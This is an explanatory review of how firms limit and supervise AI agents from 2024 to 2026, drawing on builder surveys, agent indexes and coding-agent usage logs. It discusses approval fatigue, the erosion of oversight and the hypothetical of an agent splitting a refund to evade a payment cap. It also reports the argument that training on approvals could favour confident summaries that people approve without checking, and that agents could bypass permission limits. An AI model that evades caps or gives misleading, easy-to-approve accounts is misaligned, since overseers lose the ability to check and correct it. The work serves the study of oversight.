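# How firms deploy AI agents and keep people in control of them: the evidence from 2024 to 2026

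## What does it mean for a firm to keep an AI agent under control?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending a message, over several steps. Unlike a basic chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can search a database, read the results, choose its next step and carry it out without anyone writing out the steps beforehand. Firms now use agents to write software, answer customers and change business records. Each firm has to decide what its agents may do alone, which systems they may access and who checks the results.

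### A refund agent

An online kitchenware shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer asks for a refund because a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, the agent looks up the order, checks the date against the returns policy and drafts a reply. Each lookup is a tool call, which is one action an agent takes through a tool. A turn is all the work the agent does from when it starts until it finishes, it asks a question or someone interrupts it.

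The shop can let the agent draft a reply and leave it for a clerk, send the reply, or send it and also pay the money. A mistake has different consequences in each set-up, even if the model and the wording of the email are the same. A bad draft takes up a minute of the clerk's time, whereas a bad email has already reached the customer and a bad payment has already left the account.

An approval step makes the agent wait for approval before it acts. Here, the clerk must press a button before any money is paid. Under an auto-approve setting, the agent acts without a person approving each action. The permission scope is the set of systems, data and actions that the agent can technically reach. The shop might let it read orders and pay up to €50, but give it no access to stored card details. That limit applies even when no one is watching. Later review happens after the agent has acted, as when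 a supervisor reads twenty of the week's refunds on Friday. It may stop a bad payment from being repeated, but it cannot prevent the first one.

These controls differ a lot in how much work they require. If the shop handles 300 requests a day and a clerk needs a minute for each, approval takes five hours of staff time a day. The €50 cap requires almost no work once it is in place. Five hours of near-identical decisions can also cause approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions in a row become less attentive.

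Two further terms describe how a person and an AI system divide the work. In augmentation they do a task together, going back and forth, as when the clerk asks for softer wording, rejects the second draft and adds a line about a spare lid. In automation the person hands over the task and has little further involvement. A firm can automate a task and still keep control of it. An automated refund with a €50 cap and a weekly review may be under firmer control than an augmented one in which the agent can open every record the clerk can.

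Writers use "human in the loop" to mean different things. Broadly, it means that a person takes part in a system's operation by approving, correcting or checking it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to several fields in which the person had different roles: in aviation the person was meant to prevent harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise grave actions, and in machine learning to give feedback for training. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), use the phrase only for systems in which a person reviews and approves every action. The Friday supervisor is therefore in the loop only in the broad sense.

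### Will firms keep hold of their agents?

Much of the interest in these arrangements comes from an older dispute about what decides the effects of a technology. *Introductory essay* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) argues against technological determinism, the belief that technology changes by a logic of its own and society then absorbs the effects. One of its examples is the stirrup. The historian Lynn White credited the stirrup with bringing about feudalism, because it let riders fight hard without falling off, and mounted warriors were so expensive that society had to reorganise to support them. But the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Its effect depended on conditions such as the decline of trade and the availability of land to seize. MacKenzie and Wajcman grant determinism a "partial truth", since technology does change how people live together,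 but they object that it encourages people to be passive, asking how to adapt to a technology and forgetting that they can shape it. On this view, whether a shop's agent pays refunds unsupervised depends on the owner, the payment provider and consumer law, not on anything inside the language model.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this thinking to AI and predict that firms will keep control as they adopt it, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to minding machines. They consider approval of every action an extreme and mostly impractical form of oversight. Firms can also use audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system past a set threshold, actions that people can reverse, and "least privilege", the security principle of giving each actor only the access its task requires. Firms have a commercial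 reason to use these controls, because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth running. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that benefits and risks arise when organisations deploy AI, so those organisations can intervene at many points, however fast the models improve.

The opposing worry is that a firm can gradually lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Because an agent picks its own steps, Mitchell and colleagues argue, no firm can list and test every sequence of actions in advance, so somebody has to judge the actions as they happen. That person receives plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and begins to approve out of habit. Long use also erodes the skill that oversight needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the more a system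 does, the less prepared its operator is to step in on the rare occasion when it fails. Competition also puts pressure on firms to check less. MacKenzie and Wajcman themselves observe that rivals force technical change on firms in a competitive market. A shop whose clerk checks each refund may take an afternoon to answer, for example, while a rival that approves refunds automatically takes seconds. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, in which developers count user approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, and careless approvals then favour smooth, confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

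Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the pessimists that if a person must approve everything, either that person starts approving without checking or the firm loses out to a less safe competitor. They disagree about what firms do next. A firm that gives up on approving each action may build audits and limits that work at least as well, or it may carry on without replacing the check.

A firm has a much weaker commercial reason to control an agent when other people bear the losses from the agent's mistakes. If the refund agent pays out too much, the shop loses money and will probably notice. If it turns away customers with a good claim, they bear the loss, and some of them will never complain. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the general point. They note that races to the bottom on safety were common in meatpacking, mining and steamboats, where companies could push the cost of accidents onto others,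 and that regulation ended these races by making companies bear that cost.

Neither side relies mainly on observations of firms that run agents. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the self-driving car industry, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety helped cause those outcomes, but they are comparing only four companies, in an industry where a regulator can take a firm off the road. A firm that runs a refund agent faces no comparable threat. The paper by Mitchell and colleagues is a position paper, and two of its three authors work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It draws on research into older kinds of automation, early studies of AI use and developers' own accounts of losing focus. This evidence makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how often it operates in firms. Mitchell and colleagues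 also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. That distinction is fair, but a firm can redesign the overseer's job, and the paper itself recommends ways to do so, including breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

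### The controlling network, and what can happen to it

An agent's controlling network is the people, rules, technical limits and review routines that can stop or correct it. The word "network" draws on actor-network theory, which MacKenzie and Wajcman discuss and which treats society and technology as webs of people and things. For the refund agent, the network includes the clerk, the supervisor, the €50 cap and the payment provider that freezes an account when it detects odd activity. A log that nobody opens is not part of the network. How the parts fit together matters as much as how many there are. The cap achieves little if the agent can split a €150 refund into three payments, and the Friday review achieves little if the supervisor is not authorised to change the agent's settings.

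A written rule is part of the network only to the extent that people act on it. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that in organisations generally, managers issue regulations but daily work runs largely on conventions that groups develop among themselves, and the official picture only partly matches practice. His cases concern AI that supports predictive maintenance (servicing machines before they break), so they are not direct evidence about agents. But the gap he describes is common in workplaces, and there is no obvious reason why agents would close it.

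When a firm changes how it supervises an agent, any given control can go one of four ways.

| What happens to the control | At the shop | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The firm removes it | The shop turns on auto-approve for refunds and puts nothing in place of the clerk's yes | Looser |
| It stays on paper but weakens in use | The clerk still presses the button, but no longer opens the order first | Looser, although no setting has changed |
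| It moves to another point or to software | A supervisor samples refunds after payment, or a program blocks those that break the policy | Depends on what the new check catches, and how soon |
| The firm adds a new one | An alarm halts all refunds once the day's total passes €2,000 | Tighter, if everything else stays the same |

Control is clearly looser only when a check is removed or weakens in use, because something that could have stopped the agent no longer does, and nothing has replaced it. A control that moves is harder to judge. When the shop replaces the clerk's approval with a Friday sample, it gives up the chance to prevent a bad payment, but it may gain a reviewer who reads twenty cases properly and spots a pattern that a tired clerk would have missed. That trade is reasonable for refunds, which the shop can sometimes recover, but much worse for an email that contains another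 customer's address. A program that enforces the returns policy doesn't get tired, but it will miss whatever the policy's author failed to foresee. Adding a control also doesn't always mean the agent is more tightly controlled overall. The shop may have installed its alarm because it had just raised the agent's cap from €50 to €500.

Weakening in use is the hardest of these changes to detect, because the button, the policy and the job title don't change. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates hold steady, whether reviewers spend longer on more complicated actions, and whether they disagree with the agent less as fatigue sets in. These signs are ambiguous on their own, because reviewers also approve faster when they come to trust an agent that has improved. A firm can get better evidence by planting a known mistake in the agent's output and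 checking whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues concede that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adjust their work to score well on the measures.

Removal can also be harder to undo than it looks. MacKenzie and Wajcman describe technical change as path-dependent, meaning that early choices attract further investment and learning, which can entrench them even if they were never clearly the best. They also report economists' objection that a demonstrably better alternative will usually win in the end. The shop can turn auto-approve off again in a moment, but if the clerks who knew how to judge a refund have left, the restored approval step will be much weaker than the old one.

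### What each kind of evidence can show

In usage log analysis, an AI developer studies records of how people use its own products, usually with an AI model to categorize them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used this method to study the autonomy of agents. Logs cover a great many real sessions and do not depend on anyone's memory. They can show how long a turn lasted, which tools the agent called and when a user interrupted it, but not whether the person who approved an action had read it. They also cover only one developer's customers, and that developer sells the agents and chooses what to publish.

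The largest gap in the evidence concerns the API (application programming interface), through which a firm's own software sends requests to a model. Suppose the shop's refund agent uses the API, and the model developer's log shows the model calling a tool to pay €40. The shop's software may pay at once or hold the payment until a clerk has checked it. The log can be the same in either case, because the developer can't see a review that happens later inside the shop. An analyst who counts every API action without a visible approval as unsupervised will therefore overstate how much agents do alone.

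Surveys can reach that hidden part of the firm and cover customers of many different vendors, but they collect the official account of how work is done. A manager who answers that a human approves all refunds may be describing the policy accurately but not what the clerk does. Wording matters too, because "human in the loop" can mean that a person approves every action or checks a sample once a week. Surveys that count firms "using agents" can also mislead if they don't measure how much the agents are used. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. A sponsor that sells tools for governing agents also gains from results that make firms look exposed.

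Interviews are better at uncovering the conventions that Herrmann describes and the reasons for them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests. A log would record these developers' approvals but not the assumptions behind them. But interviewers usually speak to few people, often at firms that are willing to talk, so interviews can show that a practice exists, and sometimes why, but are weak evidence of how common it is. People also misremember, and few will volunteer that they have stopped reading what they approve.

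In a field study, researchers observe or test a system in a working organisation. This is the most direct way to learn whether a control works. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health-records company Epic, that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the inputs used to build it was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which would not be known in time to help. Field studies are slow and expensive, and they usually cover only one or a few organisations that agreed to take part. People may also check more carefully when they know researchers are watching. If the study is of an agent, the product may have changed by the time the study appears.

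The changes a researcher can detect in a control therefore depend on the kind of evidence available. Suppose a developer's logs show that the refund agent now pauses for approval half as often as it did a year ago. The shop may have dropped the check or moved it to the Friday review, and the researcher would have to ask the shop which it did. To learn whether the supervisor reads the twenty refunds, someone would have to watch the supervisor or plant a bad refund among them.

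## How much freedom do firms build into the agents they deploy?

The engineers who build an agent decide in advance how far it can run before it stops and what it can change. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked such engineers about these decisions, through interviews of 30 to 90 minutes with 20 teams and an online survey that drew 306 responses, all between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the interviewed teams had an agent in full production and six were running a pilot. Of the survey responses, the main findings use only the 86 that concerned agents in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so many findings rest on far fewer than 86 answers. The researchers work at universities, at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and at IBM, which sells a platform for building agents.

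Builders can accurately report how much freedom an agent has, because limits such as a step limit or a read-only database connection are part of the code they wrote. They know much less about whether anyone reads the agent's output carefully once the agent is running.

### What the numbers cover

The main finding is that 68 percent of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A step is one small unit of work, such as calling the model or using a tool, so a single turn can contain many steps. The shop's refund agent would need only a few steps to look up an order, check the date and draft a reply.

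| Finding | Answers behind it | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before it needs user input | 41 of 60 (68%) | about 12 points |
| The agent runs at most four steps before it needs user input | 28 of 60 (47%) | about 13 points |
| The agent mainly serves the firm's own employees | 35 of 67 (52%) | about 12 points |
| The team uses human evaluation to check quality | 23 of 31 (74%) | about 15 points |
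| The agent follows a predefined workflow | 16 of 20 interviewed teams (80%) | not meaningful, because the researchers chose the teams |

The survey counts in the table are the published percentages multiplied by the number of answers. Of the 19 agents above ten steps, ten ran for tens of steps and four had no limit. The other five must have fallen in between, at hundreds of steps or more. Pan and colleagues write "at most 10" steps in their abstract and "fewer than ten" in their discussion. The abstract is correct, because the survey option was "Ten or fewer".

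The 68 percent figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 56 to 80 percent. With a share of 0.683 and 60 answers, the standard error is √(0.683 × 0.317 / 60), or about 0.06, which is multiplied by 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. This calculation assumes independent answers drawn at random, which these were not. Pan and colleagues distributed the survey through agent-focused conferences, online courses and their professional networks, and they invited people to respond again for each further system they knew, so several of the 60 agents may come from one team.

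A bigger problem is that the "user" in the survey was not always someone at the firm. The question asked how many steps an agent could run before it required user input, and an earlier question had defined the user as whoever the agent directly serves. For 40 percent of the deployed agents, that was a customer or someone else outside the firm, and for 7.5 percent it was other software. Suppose the refund agent answers a customer in four steps and then waits for the customer's next message. Its builder could truthfully tick "four or fewer", although nobody at the shop has looked at anything. So some of the pauses that Pan and colleagues describe as "human intervention" give the firm no control over the agent.

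A low step count also doesn't necessarily mean that someone imposed a limit, since some tasks are just short. When Pan and colleagues asked what determined the number of steps, the possible answers included the complexity of the problem and the unpredictability of the agent's planning, as well as preset limits. Teams they interviewed did describe hard caps on steps or model calls, but these were partly meant to keep response times and costs down.

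The figure for human evaluation should also be read with caution. The abstract describes 74 percent of agents as depending "primarily" on it, but respondents could select several methods, and about half also used one AI model to judge another's output. The options for human evaluation included expert review and having people attack the system to find weaknesses, which a team might do once before release. The answers show that most of these 31 teams had people checking quality in some way, but not that a person checks each result.

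The finding about employees is more relevant to control. Interviewed teams said they released agents inside the firm first because mistakes there did less harm and a colleague could take over. But 15 of the 20 agents in the interviews served outside business customers. Pan and colleagues report that even these agents typically assisted specialists who checked the final output, as when a nurse uses one to prepare a request for an insurer's approval.

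### The limits that teams use

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a predefined workflow, in which engineers fix the stages of a task and the agent decides only how to complete each one. For example, one agent that handles insurance cases always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some discretion within a stage, and can decide during the last one that a case needs a person, but it cannot skip or add stages. Other teams fixed the points at which the agent searches the firm's documents, rather than letting it choose whether to search. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment, with automated tests on everything it produced.

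Teams also wrote limits into the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Interviewees described prompts that grew over time as engineers added guardrails, exceptions and policy rules. Of the 33 agents with a reported prompt length, 12 percent had prompts longer than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A limit in the prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it. If the kitchenware shop writes "never refund more than €50" in the prompt, the agent may still try to refund €80, whereas a payment system that rejects anything over €50 would block the attempt.

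Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents helps site reliability engineers, the people who keep a firm's online services running. When something breaks, the agent analyses the affected systems, writes a detailed bug report and proposes a plan. An engineer then decides what to carry out. The agent cannot make the outage worse itself, but it can point the engineer to the wrong cause. Read-only access also does not keep the data the agent reads confidential. Of the 29 deployed agents with an answer on data handling, 69 percent retrieved non-public or confidential data.

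Three teams ran their agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the live systems. One of these agents rewrites old code to work with newer software. It makes and tests its changes in a copy of the real environment, and the changes reach the real code only after software has verified them. This lets the agent take many steps, including bad ones, at little risk. The protection depends on the tests, so an error they don't cover reaches the real code.

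Another team built a restricted interface between its agent and the live systems. The agent can call only the functions the team wrote for it, and it cannot see how they work. At the shop, such a function might accept an order number and take the price from the order, so the agent could not enter its own amount.

Another team tried to give the agent the same access as the person using it, so that employees could not use the agent to open files they could not open themselves. The team found this hard to enforce because tools and documents often have conflicting permissions, which could let the agent bypass the restriction. For example, a search tool might have indexed a folder of salaries that the employee is not allowed to read.

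At most eleven of the 20 teams used any of these four methods. The others may have relied on fixed workflows, prompts or human review, but the study reports no technical barrier of this kind for them.

Fifteen of the 20 agents also did not have to respond in real time, which makes human checks much easier to keep. Seven of those 15 involved human review. An agent that takes five minutes and then waits for a nurse can still be faster than a process that used to take days. A voice agent on a phone call does not have that time, because the caller hears every pause.

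### Will better models remove the limits?

Pan and colleagues see the limits as a deliberate design choice and think human involvement may last as a design principle. Their interviewees' explanations suggest that the limits may be less permanent. Teams limited agents to short workflows because agents that planned for themselves behaved unpredictably, and they kept people involved because the agents made mistakes. When 29 survey respondents ranked their challenges, 11 put core technical performance first, which includes reliability, speed and scale. Only one put transparency and governance first. If unreliability is the main reason for a limit, a more reliable model weakens the case for it.

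In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) explicitly conclude that the ten-step pattern reflects real limits on what models can do. They work at Surge AI, which builds simulated workplaces for training and testing models and so has an interest in showing that models still need training and testing. They gave a range of models 150 customer-support tasks at a fictional online shop for computer parts, with no cap on tool calls. The best model in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed about 40 percent of the tasks.

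Their examples support human review better than they support short runs. One task was to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". In one ticket, a customer wrote that her son had used her card without permission to buy something, that she found out when the package arrived, and that she wanted a refund. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but did not mark it as a return, although the customer clearly had the goods. In another task, several models searched for a brand as "Vortex Labs", which the database stored without the space, and told the customer that the shop did not carry the brand's graphics cards. A step limit can stop an agent's errors from compounding, but it would not have prevented either of these mistakes, because neither takes many steps.

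The limits also differ in how much they depend on the model being weak. A cap on steps depends on this most, because its main purpose is to stop an unreliable agent from wandering, and a team can raise the cap as results improve. A predefined workflow is harder to loosen, since someone has to redesign the agent. Matching the agent's access to the employee's has little to do with the model's quality, because an employee who may not see salaries should not see them through a better agent either. Read-only access falls in between. A team may drop it once it trusts the agent's repairs, or keep it because preventing a wrong change to a live system is well worth the minutes an engineer spends on approval.

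Upgrading a model can also break a working agent. Some interviewed teams had tuned their prompts and tests to an older model's behaviour, so they kept it running beside newer ones. If better models lead firms to give agents more freedom, this difficulty will slow the change but probably not stop it.

Four teams already used an agent that broke requests into parts and passed them to specialised agents, and several were experimenting with agents that chose their own next steps. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the survey results, for 89 agents in all, the number of steps rose. They interpret this as evidence that teams tighten control as agents move towards production. They may be right, but they surveyed teams only once and did not follow individual agents over time, so they cannot tell whether the freer prototypes will be restricted before release, released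 as they are, or never released.

Later writing on how to run agents treats most of these limits as adjustable. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes autonomy as a setting that a firm can change for each task, tool and policy. A firm can require approval beforehand, review the work afterwards, or let an agent run alone until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an action that nobody can undo. A firm that has built all three can switch between them without replacing the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), like Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects approval of every action as unworkable. It recommends that firms relax approval only for agents that have demonstrated reliability, but does not establish whether firms do so.

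Even the limits in place in 2025 raise a further difficulty. Pan and colleagues observe that sandboxes and read-only access shift the burden from getting each action right to checking the final output. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this check is unreliable, because AI systems make errors that a review of outputs alone does not catch. The objection is strongest where the output is a plausible report and weakest where tests can show whether the output is correct, as they can for much of the migrated code. In Pan and colleagues' insurance cases, for example, teams got a clear signal of an error only late, from consequences such as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

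### Have the limits held?

The interviewed teams that named their models mentioned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which were the best available at the time. Developers have released several generations since. The 68 percent figure therefore reflects decisions teams made about mid-2025 models and may not describe practice in late 2026.

The sample may also overstate how careful firms were even then. Pan and colleagues began with teams they already knew at large technology companies and added others from there, and 15 of the 20 cases came from mature organisations. Such firms have more to lose from a public mistake and more engineers to prevent one. A team that had let an agent act freely on its live systems might also have been less willing to be interviewed. But people who attend conferences on agents are probably keener than most to give agents freedom. The net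 effect is hard to guess, and Pan and colleagues present the study as a record of leading practice and do not claim that it covers all agents.

No study seems to have repeated the step question by early October 2026. The closest is *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which covers software practitioners who use AI assistants that can act. Of those surveyed, 52.3 percent check the result once the agent has finished, 50.5 percent constrain the agent in advance and 30.8 percent review its work step by step. One interviewee described directories the agent could not touch and commands it could not use. Design-time limits were clearly still common in this group. But the percentages can't show a rise or a fall, because these practitioners described how they work with an assistant, while Pan and colleagues asked builders about agents they had deployed for others.

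*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives another partial view. It documents 30 widely used agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025, based on public material and correspondence with developers, without testing the agents. It excludes internal company systems and agents built for a single field, which rules out much of what Pan and colleagues studied. It rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes.

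Thirteen of the products are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The person building an agent sets its triggers, actions and guardrails by hand, at level 1 or 2. The finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email. Staufer and colleagues found that agents from six of the 30 products could run this way with no human involvement during the task. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

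Controls during a run varied just as much. Three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four autonomous agents, including IBM's watsonx, had no documented way. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. On one of these platforms, the shop would have to halt all refunds to stop a single refund.

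The index and the survey are compatible, because a firm can use a platform that allows agents to run unattended to build one that stops after four steps. But the index shows how much the platforms leave to their customers. Seven of the 13 had documented options for setting up guardrails but no documented sandbox or other containment, so a firm that wanted its agent isolated would apparently have to arrange that itself. The firm would often have little public information about safety to guide its choice. Across all 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries, and the business platforms had the largest share of gaps, at 66 percent. Some of the missing safeguards may exist without public documentation. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when the researchers asked them to check the entries.

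An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about how developers managed their risks. But comparing the two editions does not establish a trend, because the later one covers fewer systems in more depth and selects them by different criteria. A change in the totals could come from the selection alone.

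The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the step limits have held. To find out, researchers would have to ask builders again, preferably including some of the same teams, and separate pauses when an agent waits for someone at the firm to check its work from pauses when it waits for a customer to reply.

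## How closely do users supervise agents, according to the logs?

Builders limit what an agent can do, and users decide how much freedom it gets within those limits. A user can approve each action, watch and step in, or come back when the work is done. The company that runs the agent can see some of this supervision in its usage logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of log records from late 2025 and early 2026, and concludes that experienced users change how they supervise an agent rather than stop supervising it. Anthropic sells these agents, and it uses the finding to argue against rules that would make people approve every action.

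### Two sets of records

One set of figures comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic runs the whole product, so it can follow a whole session and record how long each turn lasts, whether the user has turned on auto-approve and when the user interrupts. The figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types requests, and leave out runs started by a script, where supervision is probably lightest. Anthropic's later report *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also excludes such runs and describes them as a substantial share of activity.

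The other set is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that thousands of customers built on Anthropic's API for many kinds of work. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same run, so it judges each call separately, using the instructions and conversation that came with it.

Claude classified each API call by estimating how complex the task was, whether a person was involved, what safeguards applied and whether anyone could undo the action. It also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Anthropic's researchers could not read customers' records because of privacy rules, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. The Claude Code figures on turn length, auto-approve and interruptions depend less on this method, because software can measure them directly.

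### How long agents run before they stop

The median Claude Code turn stayed near 45 seconds, varying only between 40 and 55, but the longest turns changed much more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that new users changed the mix of turns, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

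Turn length rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it harder tasks. That is plausible, but turn length is a rough measure of how much freedom users give an agent. Turns could get shorter even as users handed over more work, because a faster model does the same work in less time and an agent that divides a job among several subagents finishes sooner.

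An agent can also spend most of a long turn waiting. *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records up to late April 2026 and comes from Jellyfish Research, whose company sells software for measuring engineering teams. One agent in its data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another did little but check on a job every ten minutes. Jellyfish also found that the longest turns spiked above 150 minutes when users began adopting Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, then settled near 90, so a new model can produce a jump in turn length.

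*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside the companies that sell these tools. The Stanford University researchers collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. About 69 percent of the sessions used Claude Code.

| Claude Code records | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes |
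| Jellyfish Research | Up to late April 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | February to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

In all three sets, most turns last a minute or less and very few last most of an hour or longer. The users differ too much between sets for the rows to show a trend. Jellyfish's median of one minute is also the lowest its method allows, because it counts turns in whole minutes, starting at one.

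Jellyfish tried to measure supervision directly, as the share of a turn's time in which a person is active. By this measure, supervision was low in 9 percent of ordinary turns and 83 percent of the longest ones. Most of that difference could come from the length of the turns alone, since two minutes of typing take up half of a four-minute turn but only about 2 percent of a 94-minute one. The measure also misses a user who reads along without typing.

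### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Anthropic found that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, ran the agent on full auto-approve in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that users who approve each action have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

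Auto-approve rose with experience partly because Claude Code asked before each action by default, so people had to find the setting and change it. The users who reached 750 sessions were also unusually active. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have wanted more automation from the start. The rise could therefore reflect both people changing their habits and differences between those who kept using the product and those who didn't.

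The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent could mean that experienced users watch more closely, or that their turns are longer. If users are equally likely to step in during any given minute, turns that last 1.8 times as long would have about 1.8 times as many interruptions, which would account for the whole rise. Anthropic's article does not break down turn length by experience, but the later report found that a request led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Expertise at a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, but if the most experienced users' turns also contained 2.4 times as many actions as beginners' turns, those users would be interrupting about a quarter less often per action.

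Another possibility, as Anthropic acknowledges, is that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 percent, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, only about 3 percent of their turns contain an interruption that supplies context or a correction.

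A more direct test would compare interruptions in sessions with and without auto-approve. The article shows only that auto-approve use and interruptions both rise with experience. For example, experienced users might run 40 percent of their sessions on auto-approve and interrupt 5 percent of turns in those sessions and just under 12 percent in the rest. The average would still be 9 percent, but in the auto-approve sessions experienced users would interrupt no more often than beginners do.

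Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, by Claude's own assessment. Anthropic concludes that staff needed to step in less because the agent had improved, yet it treats more interruptions by customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both explanations may be right, but if either a rise or a fall can be a good sign, researchers cannot tell from the number of interventions alone whether supervision is weakening. They would also need to know how many errors people missed.

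Users also interrupt an agent less often than they correct it after it has stopped. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns but pushed back after about 46 percent of their requests, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The rate of pushback was much the same when the agent had written more than 99 percent of the code that the user kept. This supports Anthropic's claim better than the interruption figures do, because it shows that people stayed involved after handing over nearly all the coding.

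Users' pushback does not show that they check agents' work thoroughly. An AI model identified the pushback, and a user who reported a failure may only have run the program and seen it break. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in code that agents wrote almost entirely, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote entirely.

Baumann and colleagues also found that users often step in just before the work starts. Claude Code has a planning mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything. The tool call that ends this mode makes up 0.1 percent of all tool calls, but 14.7 percent of the last calls before an interruption. Some of these interruptions may just be users refusing a plan the agent had submitted for approval. Either way, an objection at that point prevents more wasted or harmful work than one made halfway through.

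Over the eight months of data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code grew from under 20 percent to over 50 percent, while users interrupted the agent at a stable rate. The data may not reflect a typical firm. It excludes private company code and sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

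Logs of any kind also miss people who watch an agent without intervening. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 26.2 percent of the software practitioners surveyed said they watch which files the agent reads. How closely they watched depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how rushed they were. *Hedwig* (2026) proposes a way to adjust how much a coding agent does alone and includes a survey of 21 users, most of them very experienced. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. These answers fit Anthropic's account of what experienced users want, though the sample is tiny and the answers describe preferences rather than behaviour.

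### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. This counts as a check because it pauses the work and lets a person decide, even if nobody was watching. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it.

Some stops are more useful as checks than others. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, agents stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Another 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation before acting. All three kinds give the user a chance to redirect the work. But in 12 percent of stops, the agent was asking for missing passwords or access because it could not continue without them.

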